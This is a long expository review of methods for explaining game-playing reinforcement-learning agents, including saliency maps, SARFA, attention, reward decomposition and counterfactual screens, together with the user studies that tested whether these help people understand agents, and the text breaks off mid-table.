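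Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. The language model had no access to the agent's network, so it inferred these reasons from behaviour, as a viewer would. Six graduate students who researched reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos of the agents and endorsed about 82% of the points, counting partial matches as half. All three who reviewed one agent rejected a claim that it frequently checked for walls. Their overall agreement shows that the text described the footage well, but Admoni and colleagues did not test the claims by changing the game.

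Showing an agent's most typical behaviour can also mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of agent teams on 20 people. They answered questions about teamwork better with a summary of the agents' coordination than with each agent's most likely sequence of tasks shown side by side. An agent's usual behaviour, viewed on its own, may not match what the team usually does together.

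All these methods give every viewer the same summary. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes choosing demonstrations according to what the viewer currently believes about the agent's reward. If a viewer thinks a wall-following agent is trying to eat dots, the most useful clip has dots in the middle of the maze, even if the Q-values there are nearly equal. But it is difficult to know what a viewer believes. Huber and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people predicted actions better when the clips suited their way of reasoning, but this seemed to vary with the context.

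Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new is a harder test of a summary than matching the summary to a video. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants learned how two simulated robots behaved and then predicted the robots' actions in layouts they had not seen. The researchers also disguised the two tasks, which presumably made it harder for people to rely on what they already knew about taxis and skateboards.

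## How saliency maps are computed and what they measure

Most saliency maps measure how much one of the network's outputs changes when something in the image changes, though it is easy to mistake them for pictures of where the agent is looking. Methods differ in which output they track and how they alter the image, so two maps of the same agent on the same frame can highlight different things. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) sort the methods used on game-playing agents into four families: Jacobian, perturbation, object and attention.

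### Gradients

Jacobian maps rely on calculus. Each pixel gets the score

J(x) = |∂V/∂x|

where x is the pixel's brightness and V is the network's estimate of the total reward still to come. A pixel scores high if making it very slightly brighter or darker would move the estimate a lot.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presents saliency maps for a network that separately estimates the value of the current state, V(s), and the advantage of each action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual play from that state. In Enduro, a racing game, the value map highlighted the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little when the road was clear and lit up when a car was directly ahead, which is when steering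 matters.

Gradients are quick to compute because one backward pass through the network covers every pixel. But they describe the effect of tiny changes, and a ball that vanishes or moves changes many pixels by a large amount. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, 2018) add that the change with the greatest effect on the output may look like nothing that occurs in a real game. They found the resulting maps poor and hard to interpret.

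Some methods modify the backward pass to get cleaner saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes Grad-CAM as weighting the network's internal feature maps by importance, adding them up and keeping the positive part. Other methods use special rules to trace an output back through the layers and calculate how relevant each neuron was. Huber, Weitz and colleagues used a method of this kind to produce the green highlighting in the Ms. Pac-Man clips they showed to viewers.

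### Blurring the screen

Perturbation methods change part of the image, run the network again and compare the outputs, so they need no access to the network's internals. The hard part is removing information without adding any. A grey square over the ball hides it but also introduces four sharp edges that the network may react to.

Greydanus and colleagues therefore blur a small region. Their agents have two outputs, an "actor" that sets the probability of each action and a "critic" that estimates future reward. To score the location (i, j), they first make an altered frame:

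Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame, and A is a copy of it blurred with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. M is a Gaussian mask with a variance of 25 that peaks at (i, j) and fades out around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result matches the blurred copy near (i, j) and the original everywhere else. If the ball in Pong is there, the network's input no longer shows its exact position.

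The network then processes both frames. The actor's raw outputs are called logits, one number z per action, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z)

The score for the actor's map is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, and the critic's map uses the change in its value estimate V:

S_actor = ½‖z − z′‖²

S_critic = ½(V − V′)²

The agents received frames of 80 by 80 pixels. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 locations, and then enlarged the result to the size of the screen. They usually coloured the actor's map blue and the critic's red.

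Keeping the two maps separate is useful because they often differ. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien before the agent fired, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien once the shot was on its way. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this as the agent aiming and then expecting a reward.

### A bright patch that changes nothing

Suppose an agent has three possible actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. We then blur two parts of the screen, one at a time.

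| Blurred region | Logits | Probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | |
| The ball | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1.0 |
| The score display | 3, 2, 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 |

If the ball is obscured, the agent no longer favors any action. Obscuring the score display raises all three logits by 1, which doesn't change the agent's behavior because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Yet the score display is brighter than the ball on the map.

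Brightness in the actor's map therefore measures how much the logits changed, which may not match how much the agent's choice changed. The formula squares each logit's change, so brightness isn't proportional to the size of the change. If blurring the score display had raised every logit by 2, the display's saliency score would have been 6, again with no effect on behaviour.

The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real agents respond this way. One remedy is to compare probabilities instead of logits, as *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) does. In the invented example, this gives the ball a saliency of about 0.09 and the score display a saliency of 0. Greydanus and colleagues mention in a footnote that they chose logits because the maps came out sharper, but sharpness has no bearing on whether the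 maps are right.

When Mott and colleagues applied the blurring method to a conventional agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, the actor's map centred on the area around the character, while the critic's map mostly highlighted the score. This may be reasonable for a critic, since the score reflects how far the game has progressed and so helps predict how much reward is left. A viewer who doesn't know which map they are seeing could easily conclude that the agent uses the score to choose its moves.

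### Masking whole objects

A third family works with objects. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* proposes finding each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, painting the object over in the background colour and recording the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Unlike the squared scores, w can be negative. It is positive for a "good" object, whose presence raises the reward the agent expects, and negative for a "bad" one, such as a ghost whose presence lowers it.

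The map is easier to read because it shades whole ghosts and pills instead of vague patches. But someone has to supply the stored pictures, and the method can only test the objects they show. Greydanus and colleagues had an Enduro agent that seemed to rely on the distant mountains when it should have been tracking the car in front. An object map would miss this unless someone had supplied a picture of the mountains.

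### SARFA: specific to the action and relevant to it

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both the blurring score and the object score pick up changes that have little to do with the move being explained. In one of its chess positions, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so both older methods highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move, yet at least the methods that look at all the moves together highlight that pawn too.

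Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one ingredient to deal with each problem. To measure specificity, it applies softmax to the Q-values and takes the drop in the chosen action's share:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen action and s′ is the altered state. A change that affects all actions equally gives a Δp of zero, which removes the queen from the map. Δp doesn't remove the pawn, because the chosen move's share falls when another move improves.

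Relevance handles that case. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the others and measures how far their relative shares have shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It then computes

K = 1 / (1 + D)

so that K is close to 1 if the other actions kept their relative standing and close to 0 if they were reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients, which is low if either of them is low:

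S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If we treat the logits in the three-action example as Q-values, blurring the ball cuts the chosen action's share from 0.67 to 0.33, so Δp is about 0.33. The split between the other two actions changes from 73/27 to 50/50, which gives a D of 0.12 and a K of 0.89. The ball's saliency score is therefore about 0.48. Blurring the score display gives a Δp of 0, so its saliency score is also 0.

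| Quantity measured | Ball | Score display |
|---|---|---|
| Change in all logits | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Change in all probabilities | 0.09 | 0 |
| Change in the chosen action's Q-value | +1 | −1 |
| SARFA | 0.48 | 0 |

Each row uses a different scale, so scores for the ball and the score display can only be compared within a row. The third row gives the object score, assuming that masking has the same effect as blurring. By this measure, the score display is a "bad" object that is as influential as the ball, even though hiding it doesn't change what the agent does.

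SARFA has its own limitation in that it misses features that make the chosen action less likely. Puri and colleagues define its scores as lying between 0 and 1, so it can only credit features whose removal lowers that action's probability. If an agent flees from a ghost despite a tempting pill nearby, hiding the pill makes fleeing even more likely, so SARFA gives the pill no credit for its influence.

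Puri and colleagues tested SARFA by having three strong chess players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's maps matched the players' choices better than the older methods did. They also gave puzzles to 40 players, who solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, 41% with the blurring score and 25% with the object score. These tests show that SARFA picks out pieces that matter to a person looking for the right move. With an engine as strong as Stockfish, the same pieces probably affect the engine's choice of move, but an Atari agent may rely on something no human player would mark.

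### Attention built into the network

The methods so far analyse a finished agent. Mott and colleagues instead build a bottleneck into the agent, so that it has to select information from the screen. The first layers turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location has a "key" k, which serves as a label, and a set of "values" v that hold its content. At every step, the agent's memory issues four "queries". For each query q, the network computes a weight for every location and uses the weights to add up the values:

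weight(i, j) = exp(q · k(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · k)

answer = Σ weight(i, j) × v(i, j)

The weights for a query add up to 1, and the map displays them. A location with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the answer. The agent uses the four answers, along with the queries, its memory, and its previous action and reward, to choose its action.

Attention weights link the map to the decision more closely than perturbation does. Mott and colleagues tested this link by setting every weight below a tenth of the highest one to zero and letting the agent play four games, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. It played about as well as before, so it was getting little information from the dark areas of the map. The agent's median score over 57 games was also higher than that of two conventional networks, so the bottleneck didn't hurt its performance.

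A bright location on the map doesn't necessarily identify the object shown there. The early layers blend neighbouring pixels and carry over information from previous frames, so the content stored at one location may partly come from elsewhere. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision. The approach also requires training a new agent, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing one.

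### Testing maps against the network

A map is faithful if the regions it marks as important are the ones that drive the network's output. People can't judge this by eye, because a map that highlights the ball and paddle looks convincing whether or not the network uses them. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran what they believed to be the first computational comparison of faithfulness for game-playing agents. They trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and tested five saliency methods on 1,000 states from each game.

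Two of the methods were SARFA and the blurring score. A third, occlusion, slides a small patch of solid colour across the screen and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers the screen with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into segments, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to estimate how much each segment matters.

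In their first test, a sanity check, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how much the maps changed. A faithful map should change a great deal, since a scrambled network no longer contains what the agent learned. Most methods passed, but the blurring score barely changed when they scrambled the output layer, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action.

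To find the cause, they varied the method in two ways. Painting the region black instead of blurring it made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. So the problem came from adding up changes across all the actions, as it does in the three-action example.

The second test starts from a fully covered screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value, as a sign of how good the agent takes the state to be, and the advantage of the chosen action. They covered the screen either in black or with random pixel values. These are the average areas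 for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Output and cover | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | LIME (three versions) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
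| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |

With a black cover, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. With a cover of random pixels, a random map, which ranks the pixels in random order, beat both methods on both measures. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat every method on the advantage when the cover was random pixels. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures. Results varied widely between states, often by more than the gap between methods.

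The choice of black or random pixels as the cover mattered so much because occlusion and SARFA had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched SARFA to blurring, its advantage score rose from −0.74 to 1.12 with random pixels and fell from 1.70 to 0.23 with black. Each map mainly showed how the agent reacts to one kind of damage to the image, even though the researchers had tuned every method for the test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings in all.

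Huber and colleagues also noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the in-game score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. They don't treat this as an error by the other methods, because the score is a good indicator of a state's value, though it is a poor explanation of why the agent chose a particular action, such as turning left.

Similar problems arise with medical images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which output the researchers measure. For game-playing agents, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only two earlier studies that moved towards a systematic, quantitative analysis of saliency maps. One found that agents' maps in Atari games grew more like patterns of human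 gaze over training, and that this was associated with better play. This is evidence about learning, but a map can resemble human gaze without being faithful to the network.

### From sensitivity to goals

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would show only which pixels in the current frame the agent's output is sensitive to. A viewer who concludes that the agent wants the highlighted object is inferring more than the map shows.

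Saliency maps don't show whether the agent is approaching an object or avoiding it. In Ms. Pac-Man, blurring a ghost that the agent is fleeing changes the logits, and so does blurring a blue ghost that it is chasing, so the map highlights both. In the three-action example, blurring the ball changed the logits by −1, 0 and +1, but the opposite change of +1, 0 and −1 would have produced the same score. SARFA doesn't solve this problem, because hiding either ghost can make the chosen move less likely. The object score has a sign, but it shows whether an object improves the agent's prospects, not whether the agent is heading for it. A shield in Space Invaders could count as "good" while the agent stays behind it.

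Maps also don't show when an object will matter. If an agent is heading for a power pill on the far side of the maze but is in a corridor with only one sensible move, hiding the pill won't change that move, so the actor's map won't highlight it. The critic's map does reflect the future, but the critic combines all later rewards into one number, so the map may highlight an object because it matters in the next second or because it will matter much later.

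Saliency maps are even harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the latest frame, but their agents remember earlier ones. When the ball approached their Pong agent, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements and didn't need to watch the ball in every frame. A reader can't tell from the map alone whether the agent ignores the ball or has already worked out where it is going. Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the agent's memory signal by 1%, which had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledge that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

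Mott and colleagues point out that perturbation maps can't reveal decisions based on something that is absent. Their own Ms. Pac-Man agent appeared to scan the paths ahead for ghosts. The agent may take a path because it has no ghosts, but blurring that path leaves it empty, so the map doesn't show that the absence mattered.

Finally, the agent never saw the altered images in training, because the game never draws a half-blurred ball or a black hole in the maze. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's response to such images may not be well defined. Some of the agents that Huber and colleagues tested gave a higher value to a completely covered screen than to the real one. A strong reaction to a blurred ghost may therefore come partly from the blur. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem by moving objects within the game itself, so that the agent still saw a normal screen, and then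 checking whether the researchers' interpretation still held.

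## Whether saliency maps and reward displays improve viewers' understanding

A saliency map can help someone catch a mistake even if it represents the network imperfectly, so its usefulness to viewers has to be tested separately from its accuracy. Researchers at Oregon State University ran such tests in three studies, using agents whose faults they already knew. One used saliency maps, one compared them with a display of expected rewards, and one used altered game screens.

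### A Breakout agent that read the answers

Greydanus and colleagues set out to build an agent that scored well for a bad reason. They took a strong agent for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and encoded its favoured move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. They then trained a new agent to copy those moves, which it could do by reading the hint pixels and ignoring the rest of the frame. They trained a control agent in the same way but put random values in its hint pixels, so it had to use the rest of the frame.

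Both agents scored at or above a human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. They call the first agent "overfit", meaning it relies on a quirk of its training setting and would presumably fail without it.

They then surveyed 31 students. Everyone watched a video of each agent and answered some questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

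| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain video | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| The overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The improvement is a net change of seven people. The paper reports no significance test, and the result would depend on how many people switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away from it, a sign test gives p ≈ 0.016. If ten switched to it and three switched away, p ≈ 0.09.

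The study also had no group that watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. A second look is less likely to explain the answers to another question, which asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. For the overfit agent, 21 people (67.7%) said the ball after the plain video, and 21 named the hint pixels after the saliency video. At least three of the people who named the hint pixels must still not have chosen the control agent as more robust, so knowing what an agent relies on didn't always lead people to the conclusion the researchers expected.

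The flaw was also unusually easy for a saliency map to reveal. The hint pixels sat in a fixed spot where nothing in the game happens, so a bright patch there looks wrong even to someone who doesn't know how the map works. The maps were less clear about the control agent. The number of people who said it mainly used the ball fell from 13 to 10. Greydanus and colleagues thought this was probably because the maps showed the agent tracking the paddle and bricks as well. In the Ms. Pac-Man study of clips with and without saliency maps, none of the agents had such an obvious flaw, and the maps made no significant difference.

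### Splitting the reward into bars

Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain and lose from each possible action, which saliency maps do not. Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars, alone and together with saliency maps, in their small strategy game.

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters and has to attack an object in one quarter. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its allies. Once it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The game ends when the tank is destroyed.

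To produce the bars, researchers have to divide the reward into named types before training starts. Here there were six, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the split doesn't change how it decides. After each move, it updates every component:

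Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [R_c(s, a) + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The learning rate α, which was 0.1 in this study, sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate. This method is called SARSA.

Suppose the agent can attack a large enemy fort or a small one. These invented numbers leave out towns and cities:

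| Expected future reward | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +60 | +35 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +70 | +80 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −25 | −40 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −15 | −30 |
| Total | 90 | 45 |

The totals show a viewer only that the agent rates attacking the large fort 45 points higher. The bars also show that 30 of those points come from lower expected harm to friendly forts, although neither attack hits a friendly fort. A viewer who notices this has a reason to ask what the agent predicts will happen later.

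### What 124 people made of the strategy game

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of these, 97 had played real-time strategy games, the kind used in the study, for at least 10 hours. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 30 to 32, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. In sessions of about two hours, participants made their 14 predictions, saw their group's explanation, if any, after each one, and then described the agent's method.

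The program made these saliency maps by changing one property of an object, such as turning an enemy into an ally or altering its health by 30%, and recording how much a Q-value (the agent's estimate of the future reward from an action) changed. The tutorial introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to grasp, but a fort could be bright because the agent's estimate would change if the fort were friendly, which has little to do with looking at it. The study can't show whether an accurate description would have helped people more or just confused them.

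People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw no reward bars (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.086).

The figures in the journal version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), imply that participants with both displays scored about 23 marks higher on average than those with neither, on a scale where the four basic concepts are worth 100 in total. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 31, so someone with both displays would outscore someone with neither roughly 70% of the time. This gain is useful but amounts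 to less than one basic concept.

Neither display alone significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. But each group had about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it doesn't establish that the displays only work together. The group that saw both displays also saw more saliency maps, with one row for each of the four possible actions instead of the saliency-only group's single row, which may have contributed to the result.

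The marking probably favoured the reward bars somewhat. Participants earned 25 marks for writing that the agent acts to maximise its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars. Those 36 were right about the agent, but they may have learned its aim from the tutorial's description of the bars, and one sentence of instructions might have taught them the same thing.

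### An agent afraid of hurting its allies

The most interesting effect of the reward bars was that they helped some participants notice what Anderson and colleagues call the agent's "paranoia". The agent predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although the trained agent apparently never attacked an ally if it had any other choice. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars.

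The cause was the agent's training, during which it sometimes chose its target at random to find out what would happen. It did so on 90% of moves at first and on 10% by the end. If two of the four objects on a map were allies, a random choice would hit one of them half the time, so even late in training the agent would attack an ally on about 5% of its moves. SARSA learns from the actions the agent takes next, including these accidental attacks, so the penalties for them became part of the agent's Q-values. Those Q-values stayed the same after training ended, even though the random moves stopped.

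The bars therefore accurately showed a mistaken prediction by the agent. Footage of the finished agent couldn't have revealed this prediction directly, because the predicted accidents no longer happened. But 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars didn't mention it. Some of them may have noticed it and left it out, since the researchers only asked for a few sentences about the agent's method.

This fear also affected how the agent treated its own survival. The participant with the highest-scoring description worked out that the agent assigned long-term value to its own destruction, because a weakened tank might have to attack allies to stay alive. A viewer who imagines playing the game would more likely assume that the tank tries to protect itself. The rubric deducted 15 marks for claiming this, the same as for naming a completely wrong objective and more than for any other error.

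Deducting marks for this idea is reasonable when judging a description of the agent's overall goal, but the same idea could help someone predict a single decision. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. One person with both displays predicted this correctly, reasoning that the move would bring enough benefit and "also maintain its HP", or health, though that reason might well have lost marks as a general description of the agent.

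Saliency maps also seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, such as its tendency to make suicidal attacks when its health was low. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen saliency maps. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because about half of all participants had seen them, so chance alone would put seven or eight of the 15 in those groups. The result for reward bars is much harder to attribute to chance, since all eight people who noticed the agent's paranoia were in the reward-bar groups.

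### When more explanation made prediction worse

On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007, a difference of about half a standard deviation). People with both displays had 24 bars to consider, each with its own five saliency maps. They also reported more time pressure than the separate effects of the two displays would predict.

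Their behaviour fits these complaints. At every decision, they took longer than the researchers expected from adding together the extra time people took with each display alone, although the additional rows of maps may account for some of this. They also ran out of time on 17 decisions, only about 4% of their total, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Participants predicted each move before seeing an explanation of it, so an explanation could help only if they learned something from it that applied to later moves. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

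At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Two participants' answers at the sixth decision illustrate how this could happen. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and one participant who saw neither display predicted this for that reason. A participant with both displays considered the tank's own health, then which objects were friendly, then the agent's supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong target.

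This pattern may be partly luck. If the four groups finished in random order at every decision, there would be about a one in ten chance of the same two groups coming first and last at three or more of the 14 decisions. The participants' comments and the time they took make overload a plausible explanation, but the predictions alone don't prove it.

Reward bars seemed to help when the agent did something a human player would find odd. It ignored enemy tanks whenever there was another enemy on the map, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. At the fourth decision, most people expected it to attack the tank. Of the 19 people who predicted correctly, 13 had seen reward bars. None of the six bars was for tanks, which may have made it easier to see that the agent had little reason to attack one.

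The reward bars also changed how people made their predictions. People who saw only reward bars tried to imagine the next set of bars for an average of 3.5 of their 14 predictions, while people who saw only saliency maps tried to imagine the next maps for an average of 1.0. The reward-bar group also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group, 9.1 times compared with 11.6 for people without explanations. Everyone in the reward-bar group predicted the tenth decision incorrectly. Anderson and colleagues suspect that they spent too much time studying the bars and too little looking at the game map.

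### Showing what would have changed the agent's move

Saliency maps and reward bars leave the game screen unchanged. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe how they made the altered screens for their test with a flawed Space Invaders agent. In that game, a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers.

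To make such a screen, their method first compresses the original one into a short code that leaves out, as far as possible, anything that would reveal the agent's action. A second network learns to redraw the screen from that code together with the agent's action probabilities. The method then searches the agent's internal representation for the nearest point at which it would prefer a different action:

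minimise ‖z* − z‖², subject to the agent preferring action a′ at z*

Here z is the agent's internal state for the original screen, and z* is the altered state. The drawing network takes the original code and the new action probabilities and produces a matching picture. If an alien is missing from the picture, the viewer can infer that the alien mattered.

These pictures come from a network that has learned which screens tend to go with which actions, so some of them could never appear in the game. One picture from a submarine game showed two submarines, one in each place where the player might have been. In a separate test, 30 people rated how real Space Invaders images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00.

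### Finding an agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues needed several attempts to create a flaw that people couldn't detect from footage. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, which revealed the flaw. One that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game behind the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the aliens never learned to play well. They finally hid the agent's own ship. After much longer training than usual, this agent scored about as well as a normal one.

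The researchers recruited 60 people who weren't machine learning experts. Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a full game by each agent, and said which agent had a malfunction and which of four objects it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, 10 for each agent, and noted which objects each agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own answers, they answered the original questions again.

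Half of the participants saw the generated screens. The other half saw "nearest-neighbour" screens, which were real frames, drawn from a collection of 25 million, in which the agent had been in a similar internal state but had acted differently. For both groups, highlighting marked the differences from the original screen.

| | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Nearest-neighbour screens: before | Nearest-neighbour screens: after |
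|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Named the hidden object | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The paper's significance tests are inconsistent. It gives two very different p-values, 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹, for the improvement with generated screens, and one passage reports a significant improvement for the nearest-neighbour group, whose accuracy fell. The counts are a better guide. A gap of 27 to 14 between two groups of 30 would rarely arise by chance, and both groups had the same chart and second attempt, so neither can explain the gap.

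Before seeing the explanations, none of the 60 people identified both the flawed agent and the hidden object. Random guessing would get both right one time in eight, so seven or eight people should have succeeded by luck. It probably didn't occur to them that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship, which is another case where people's assumptions about players kept them from considering the right answer.

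The nearest-neighbour screens were real, but they often differed from the original in too many ways. Some had extra aliens, and some came from a game that had just restarted. In at least one case the flawed agent's ship had moved, which hid the flaw people were looking for. Everyone in both groups still said the explanations were useful, even though one group got worse at finding the flawed agent.

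The generated screens gave a simple clue to the flaw, because the ship sometimes moved in the normal agent's screens but never in those of the flawed agent, which couldn't see it. Huber and colleagues later found the same pattern with their own method of generating images. Neither method moved the ship for the flawed agent, even when they asked for the opposite of its original action, so the clue doesn't depend on one particular image-generating network.

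Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the flawed agent so that its pictures would show more obvious changes. Some participants may have picked it out because its pictures looked different. But that difference wouldn't have told them which object was missing, so the fact that 18 people correctly named the ship is better evidence that the explanations worked.

### Whether the viewer's background matters

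All three studies recruited people without AI expertise, so they can't show whether experts would have used the displays better. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggests that people familiar with the technical side of computing differed from others in how confident they felt about explanations and how understandable they found them. The paper proposes giving both groups the same explanation. In *The Who in XAI*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues compare people with and without AI training. The nearest-neighbour group showed that how an explanation comes across is separate from whether it makes people's beliefs more accurate.

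The strategy-game study has some evidence on how experience with games, though not with AI, relates to accuracy. Among people who saw no explanations, those with at least 10 hours of experience wrote better descriptions of the agent (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.31 with saliency maps, −0.02 with reward bars and −0.19 with both. One interpretation is that experienced players learned more from watching the agent play, and that the reward bars gave everyone else much of the same information. The groups were small, and experience made almost no difference to how well people predicted the agent's moves.

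### The errors each display can expose

A saliency map is most useful when an agent relies on something that has a definite place on the screen and that a viewer already knows is irrelevant. It can also suggest that an agent is neglecting something important, but finding the reason may take expertise. When Greydanus and colleagues saw from saliency maps that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts, they looked at the reward function and found that there was no penalty for getting caught. A viewer without access to the reward function might have concluded that the agents were careless.

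Reward bars can reveal an agent's mistaken expectation even when it doesn't visibly affect play, and altered screens can reveal a blind spot if they change little else. None of the three studies tested whether a display helps people notice that an agent has learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

The imaginary agent that follows walls instead of eating dots suggests this would be harder. In ordinary mazes, where the dots lie along the walls, a saliency map would probably highlight both together. A network that draws altered screens would have learned from the same mazes and might always move the dots and walls together. Reward bars could mislead viewers, because the designers choose the labels. As the agent followed a wall, the bar for dots would be tall, and a viewer would take this to confirm that the agent wanted the dots. The display would give the viewer a reason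 to doubt this only in a changed maze, if the bar for dots stayed tall along a bare wall.

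## Whether viewers can identify the reward an agent was trained on

Towers and colleagues showed viewers an explanation of one agent's behaviour and asked which of four rewards it had been trained on. The researchers call this task goal identification.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, one for each of these rewards:

| Goal | Reward during training |
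|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
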